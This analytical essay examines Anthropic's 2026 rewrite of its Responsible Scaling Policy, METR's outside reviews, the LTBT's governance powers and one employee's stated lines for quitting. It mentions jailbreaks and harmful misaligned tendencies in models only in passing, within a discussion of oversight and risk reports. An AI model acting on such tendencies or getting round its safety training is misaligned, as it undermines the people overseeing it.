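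In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Under earlier, tighter terms, Anthropic could have blocked or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it did neither.

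So his claim that there were no auditors is out of date, but his claim about standards is less dated. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic still wrote that there were "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its risk reports, and called the practice an experiment. Safety cases, once a young research field, are now central to the policy, in which Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems are safe.

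Version 3 also contains answers to most of the questions he had raised about auditors:

- **Selection:** Reviewers need experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and reasons to be candid. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, or family, romantic or household ties to its staff. The LTBT must approve the choice.
- **Access:** They receive the risk report within a week of the board and the LTBT, with only the redactions that Anthropic needs for legal reasons.
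- **Publication:** Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may criticise its conduct, but can't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

The policy requires this review only when two conditions are both met. The first is that Anthropic concludes a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. That means either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. The second is that the public report is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions.

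Since April 2026 the LTBT has also been able to request a review. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* says the LTBT hadn't done so for the August risk report, and urges it to request one next time. Much of the outside review in 2026 therefore seems to have gone beyond what the policy required. GovAI still found that the risk reports relied largely on what Anthropic said about itself.

The new arrangement also has critics, including Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR can't stop a release. It has acknowledged the social ties, and the policy's conflict rules don't cover ordinary friendships.

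METR has, however, publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

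This bears on what Hatfield-Dodds said about pretraining in 2024. To judge the danger, outsiders need evidence of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but some of that evidence would also help a competitor catch up. Publishing it would have both a safety benefit and a drawback, and it isn't obvious which is larger. Private auditing makes his position easier to defend than it was in 2024, because somebody outside the company now sees the evidence. But it wouldn't satisfy Pace, since the public still gets METR's judgement instead of direct answers.

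### "No comment"

Hatfield-Dodds still supported the confidentiality policy in early 2026. Asked about a message concerning remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, he wrote that he had seen it but "per our confidentiality policy, no comment". He called this a Glomar response, a refusal to confirm or deny something. The refusal has to cover false rumours too, because if he denied those, people could take his silence about other rumours as confirmation.

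He added that Amodei had not talked about superintelligence or AI improving itself. He also said that LessWrong commenters often assumed a "shared ontology that just doesn't exist", meaning that they read their own concepts into what other people said.

He has also become more reluctant to argue in public. He wrote that the loose paraphrases he complains of are "a strong disincentive from any public engagement". When discussing version 3 in 2026, he offered to read concrete suggestions for improving the policy and to argue inside Anthropic for any he agreed with, but he doubted that debating them in public would be a good use of his time and energy. Arguing internally may well be the more effective way to change the policy, though critics who take up the offer may never learn what happened to their suggestions.

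## What would make him leave Anthropic, and why did the 2026 rewrite not do so?

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen published a LessWrong essay arguing that Anthropic's founding researchers had sped up AI development while claiming to put safety first. Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that he had joined the company because he saw it as "an extraordinarily good way" to help AI turn out well for humanity, and that he hadn't changed his mind. He thought many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong, and said he "would have quit and spoken out years ago otherwise". He said he didn't have the time and energy to answer in detail, and that his views were based partly on information that isn't public.

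He added that he would quit if any of his "written lines" were crossed, and a reader asked what they were. He had written some of them down before he joined, and others when a new subject such as the RSP or the LTBT came up. Some are "hard" lines, which means that he leaves if a particular event happens. Others are "soft" and depend on his best judgement, sometimes with a note on how to exercise it. For instance, he won't count his pay or the donations he has pledged as a reason to stay or keep quiet. He wasn't comfortable publishing the full list, but gave four examples of what would make him leave:

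- He comes to think that Anthropic is "on net bad for the world".
- Anthropic abolishes the LTBT and puts nothing good in its place.
- A "severe or willful violation of our RSP, or misleading the public about it".
- He stops trusting the integrity of the company's leaders.

He didn't label these as hard or soft. The second comes closest to an observable event, although someone would still have to judge the replacement. Writing such lines down early makes it harder to rationalize crossing them later, which is also Anthropic's argument for setting safety standards in advance. But the third line refers to a document that Anthropic can rewrite.

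### How much power does the trust have?

Ryan Greenblatt, who had disputed the pause in version 1 of the RSP, doubted that abolishing the LTBT would change much. He thought the trust exercised no meaningful oversight, and that Anthropic's leaders had strong control over board appointments and weren't trying to change that.

Hatfield-Dodds called it "simply false" that the leaders controlled appointments. They might influence the trustees, but the trust's Class T shares entitled it to appoint a majority of the board. Removing that right would require the trust's approval or "extremely difficult amendments" to its arrangements. Anthropic also consulted the trust about changes to the RSP and gave it reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. He saw the trust as a backstop rather than a day-to-day manager. He trusted the current leaders, but wanted something legally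 binding to stop the company from drifting towards its shareholders' interests as the stakes rose and new people took over.

Greenblatt accepted the legal point but said that by control he had meant influence in practice, like the influence Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had over recent appointments to its board. He cited a *Time* article in which Anthropic's general counsel had apparently reassured investors that "what happened at OpenAI", whose board had fired Altman, couldn't happen to them. Greenblatt thought the article understated the trust's legal power, which also worried him because an institution becomes weaker when people believe it is weak. He also complained that the trust had made its appointments late, left seats empty and chosen directors who had too little expertise and weren't working on the job full time.

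Hatfield-Dodds replied that the article was "materially wrong about a bunch of stuff" and that taking a few months to find the right person was fine. He had spent about a decade on non-profit boards and committees that appointed them, and he found governance discussions on LessWrong "very deeply frustrating" because almost nobody seemed to know how these structures normally work. Greenblatt answered that normal governance wouldn't be good enough for a company trying to build the most dangerous technology ever. He suggested that the trust hire its own staff, including an alignment researcher Anthropic couldn't fire, and that Amodei tell employees he wouldn't fight the board if it tried to remove him.

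Hatfield-Dodds was right about the law, but that doesn't settle what happens in practice. He wrote that he hadn't seen any problems with the trust's oversight. This is weak evidence, because the trust is a backstop that matters only when the leaders depart from the mission.

Anthropic's filing to go public has since made the legal position clearer. Under the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, the trust keeps its power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders will jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and public investors will share the other 49.9%. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in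 the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date. Four of the five trustees were in place at the time: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

This structure suits the purpose Hatfield-Dodds had described, because outside shareholders can't outvote everyone else to push the company towards profit, and the trust will remain after the founders have gone. But the filing also supports Greenblatt's view. The founders will formally control the directors the trust doesn't choose. Employees will receive Class E shares, which vote only on "certain limited matters", and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Greenblatt had named employee loyalty as a major source of Amodei's power, and on this reading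 loyal employees will also be able to support him with some formal votes.

The second line hasn't been crossed, because the trust still exists. As published, that line wouldn't cover a trust that survived with fewer powers. Hatfield-Dodds would have to assess that case under one of the lines that depend on his judgement.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3, which separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

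The difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is largest for AI that can automate AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that nobody, including the most capable states, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using their models or stealing the weights. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It says it can't promise to meet the industry standard alone, because if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

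Anthropic must now publish risk reports explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, but the goals are "not hard commitments". It has promised to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that cross the research-automation threshold: when it is clearly ahead of everyone else, and when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a good case for safety, and it has to match them.

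The rewrite also changed the trust's role. Under version 3, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report before sharing it with the board and the trust. The reports come every three to six months rather than with each model, so the policy no longer guarantees that the trust will receive one before a release. That guarantee was part of Hatfield-Dodds's case for calling the trust's oversight meaningful. In return, the trust has gained a veto in one important case, described below, and, since April, a right to regular briefings.

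Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3, gave his own reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the capabilities for which the old policy required security against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that the effect was similar.

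He didn't think such a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic had adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. Nine months later, after a good deal of work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thought a company that paused inside it would look "deluded and over-alarmist".

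He also thought the old rules were distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have done Anthropic great damage, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls. That pressure is a good reason to distrust assessments made under the old policy, but a critic would expect the same argument from a company that wanted to drop its promise once it became hard to keep.

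Karnofsky wanted goals that were ambitious but achievable. He said many teams with other priorities had cooperated on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) because the RSP had made those defences a declared company goal. Teams had not made a similar effort to prepare for ASL-4, since nobody knew how to reach the target. He compared this to a runner who goes faster chasing a personal record than chasing the world record.

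### Updating or violating?

Karnofsky acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter under his post said that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. In 2023, for example, Hubinger had answered a critic by pointing to the bolded sentence about pausing and calling the critic's view "exceedingly lazy".

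Hubinger replied that he had been defending the clarity of the text and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change it. The commenter compared this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy and shares them. The comparison is fair about the user's expectations, but it leaves out Anthropic's stated safety reasons for the change, which readers can assess separately.

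In March 2026, apparently on the 18th, Hatfield-Dodds answered a LessWrong user who had returned to his old list of conditions for quitting. The user asked why version 3 wasn't a wilful violation of the RSP and, if it wasn't, what would be, apart from the leaders turning out to be untrustworthy.

He distinguished an update from a violation, and he also defended this update on its merits. He thought following version 2 would have led to bad results, and wrote that cost wasn't his problem with it. He thought version 3 was the better response to present circumstances. The world had "mostly underperformed" his hopes in 2023 and 2024 for government action on catastrophic risks, and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments. Karnofsky, by contrast, called the lack of regulation old news and said the rewrite was mainly about correcting design flaws.

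The distinction between updating and violating is sound, but it makes the third line much weaker than it looks. If Anthropic had trained a model past one of the higher thresholds without the required security in January 2026, that could have been a severe violation and a reason for him to leave. By March, the rules allowed this if the company explained itself in a risk report. Hatfield-Dodds seems aware of the problem. He wrote that an update he considered bad "might well trigger" his lines about net harm or the integrity of the leaders, "but this one doesn't", so he relies on his own judgement to guard against a bad rewrite.

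### His five examples

He also listed five things that would count as wilful or serious violations. Anthropic has revised version 3 four times since February, but all five still have some basis in version 3.4.

1. Going ahead "on a marginal-risk justification without Board + LTBT approval". This kind of justification holds that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose it. If it plays a major role in a decision, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. The rule is still in clause 3.4(5), as he cited it.
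2. Breaking the promises that apply when Anthropic is in the lead. They are still in Appendix A. Anthropic must delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
3. "Knowingly misleading content in a risk report." The closest rule is clause 3.2, in which Anthropic says it intends the reports to be "direct, candid, and informative".
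4. "Over-redacting risk reports for external reviewers." Clause 3.6.2 still permits only redactions made for legal reasons, but Anthropic may now divide a report among several reviewers, so no single one has to see all of it.
5. "Retaliating against a noncompliance reporter." Anthropic still promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy, although the clause he cited as 4(3) is now 4(4).

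The list answers the user's question, since each item is more specific than a general loss of trust, but outsiders would struggle to detect most of them. Anthropic's August report, *Risk Report* (2026), argues that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies Anthropic has already found in its models, is low. If that is wrong, only someone with internal evidence could tell whether the people who wrote it had known. Fewer employees now have that evidence. In February, Anthropic promised to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has promised this only for at least 200 people. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the material is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. It isn't public whether Hatfield-Dodds is one of the 200.

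The second example has changed most since he wrote it, because Anthropic has redefined the research-automation threshold that triggers it. In February a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The doubling test in version 3.4 measures the pace of AI progress as a whole. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9x, and a year at double speed would bring 9 × 9, or 81x.

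Anthropic also clarified in July that the test isn't met if AI dramatically speeds up research but something else slows it down by as much, arguing that progress would then probably continue at the same rate. The company could therefore have a clear lead and rely heavily on AI for its research without having to delay, unless its models could also replace its whole research staff, which is the other test.

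Anthropic can still pause when no clause requires it, as it spelled out in version 3.1, in April, after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer. It used that freedom to some extent on 30 November, when it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's latest steps as voluntary and still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The decision is some evidence for Hatfield-Dodds's view of version 3, since Anthropic gave up much of its obligation to pause but kept at least some of its willingness. However, a voluntary pause is less than many readers thought they had been promised, because the company can end it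 whenever it likes.

### Was the public misled?

Another commenter used the wording of the third line against him. They guessed that most people had understood the RSP to mean "we won't do this" rather than "we won't do this… unless we publicly change our mind first". Either those people were right and Anthropic had broken an implicit promise to keep its commitments, or they were wrong and it had let much of the public be misled. Misleading the public about the RSP is also on his list.

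The charge of a broken promise is the weaker one. Every version of the policy allowed for changes, and the commenter didn't accuse Anthropic of skipping the procedure for making them. Any promise never to use that procedure for a major retreat would have to have been made outside the text, for example by employees in conversation. Mowshowitz regards the commitments as broken, but wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later". In his view, a broken commitment needn't count heavily against the leaders' integrity.

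The charge of misleading people is harder to answer. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression it had given. He says the previous policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But Anthropic itself now describes that policy as having "committed" it to safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The company can hardly blame readers for missing a warning that its own summary leaves out.

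Whether this crosses Hatfield-Dodds's line depends on what "severe or willful" covers. In 2025, months before the rewrite, Greenblatt asked whether the phrase applied only to violating the policy or also to misleading the public about it. He added that Anthropic's leaders hadn't corrected a well-known misconception about the RSP that suited them, though he didn't consider this a severe violation.

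If any misleading of the public counts, Karnofsky's admission comes close to meeting the condition. If it has to be severe or wilful, someone would need to show that the damage was serious, or that the leaders knew about the misunderstanding and chose not to correct it. Hatfield-Dodds is better placed than his readers to know what the leaders understood at the time, but he isn't known to have answered Greenblatt's question about the wording or the later commenter's argument.
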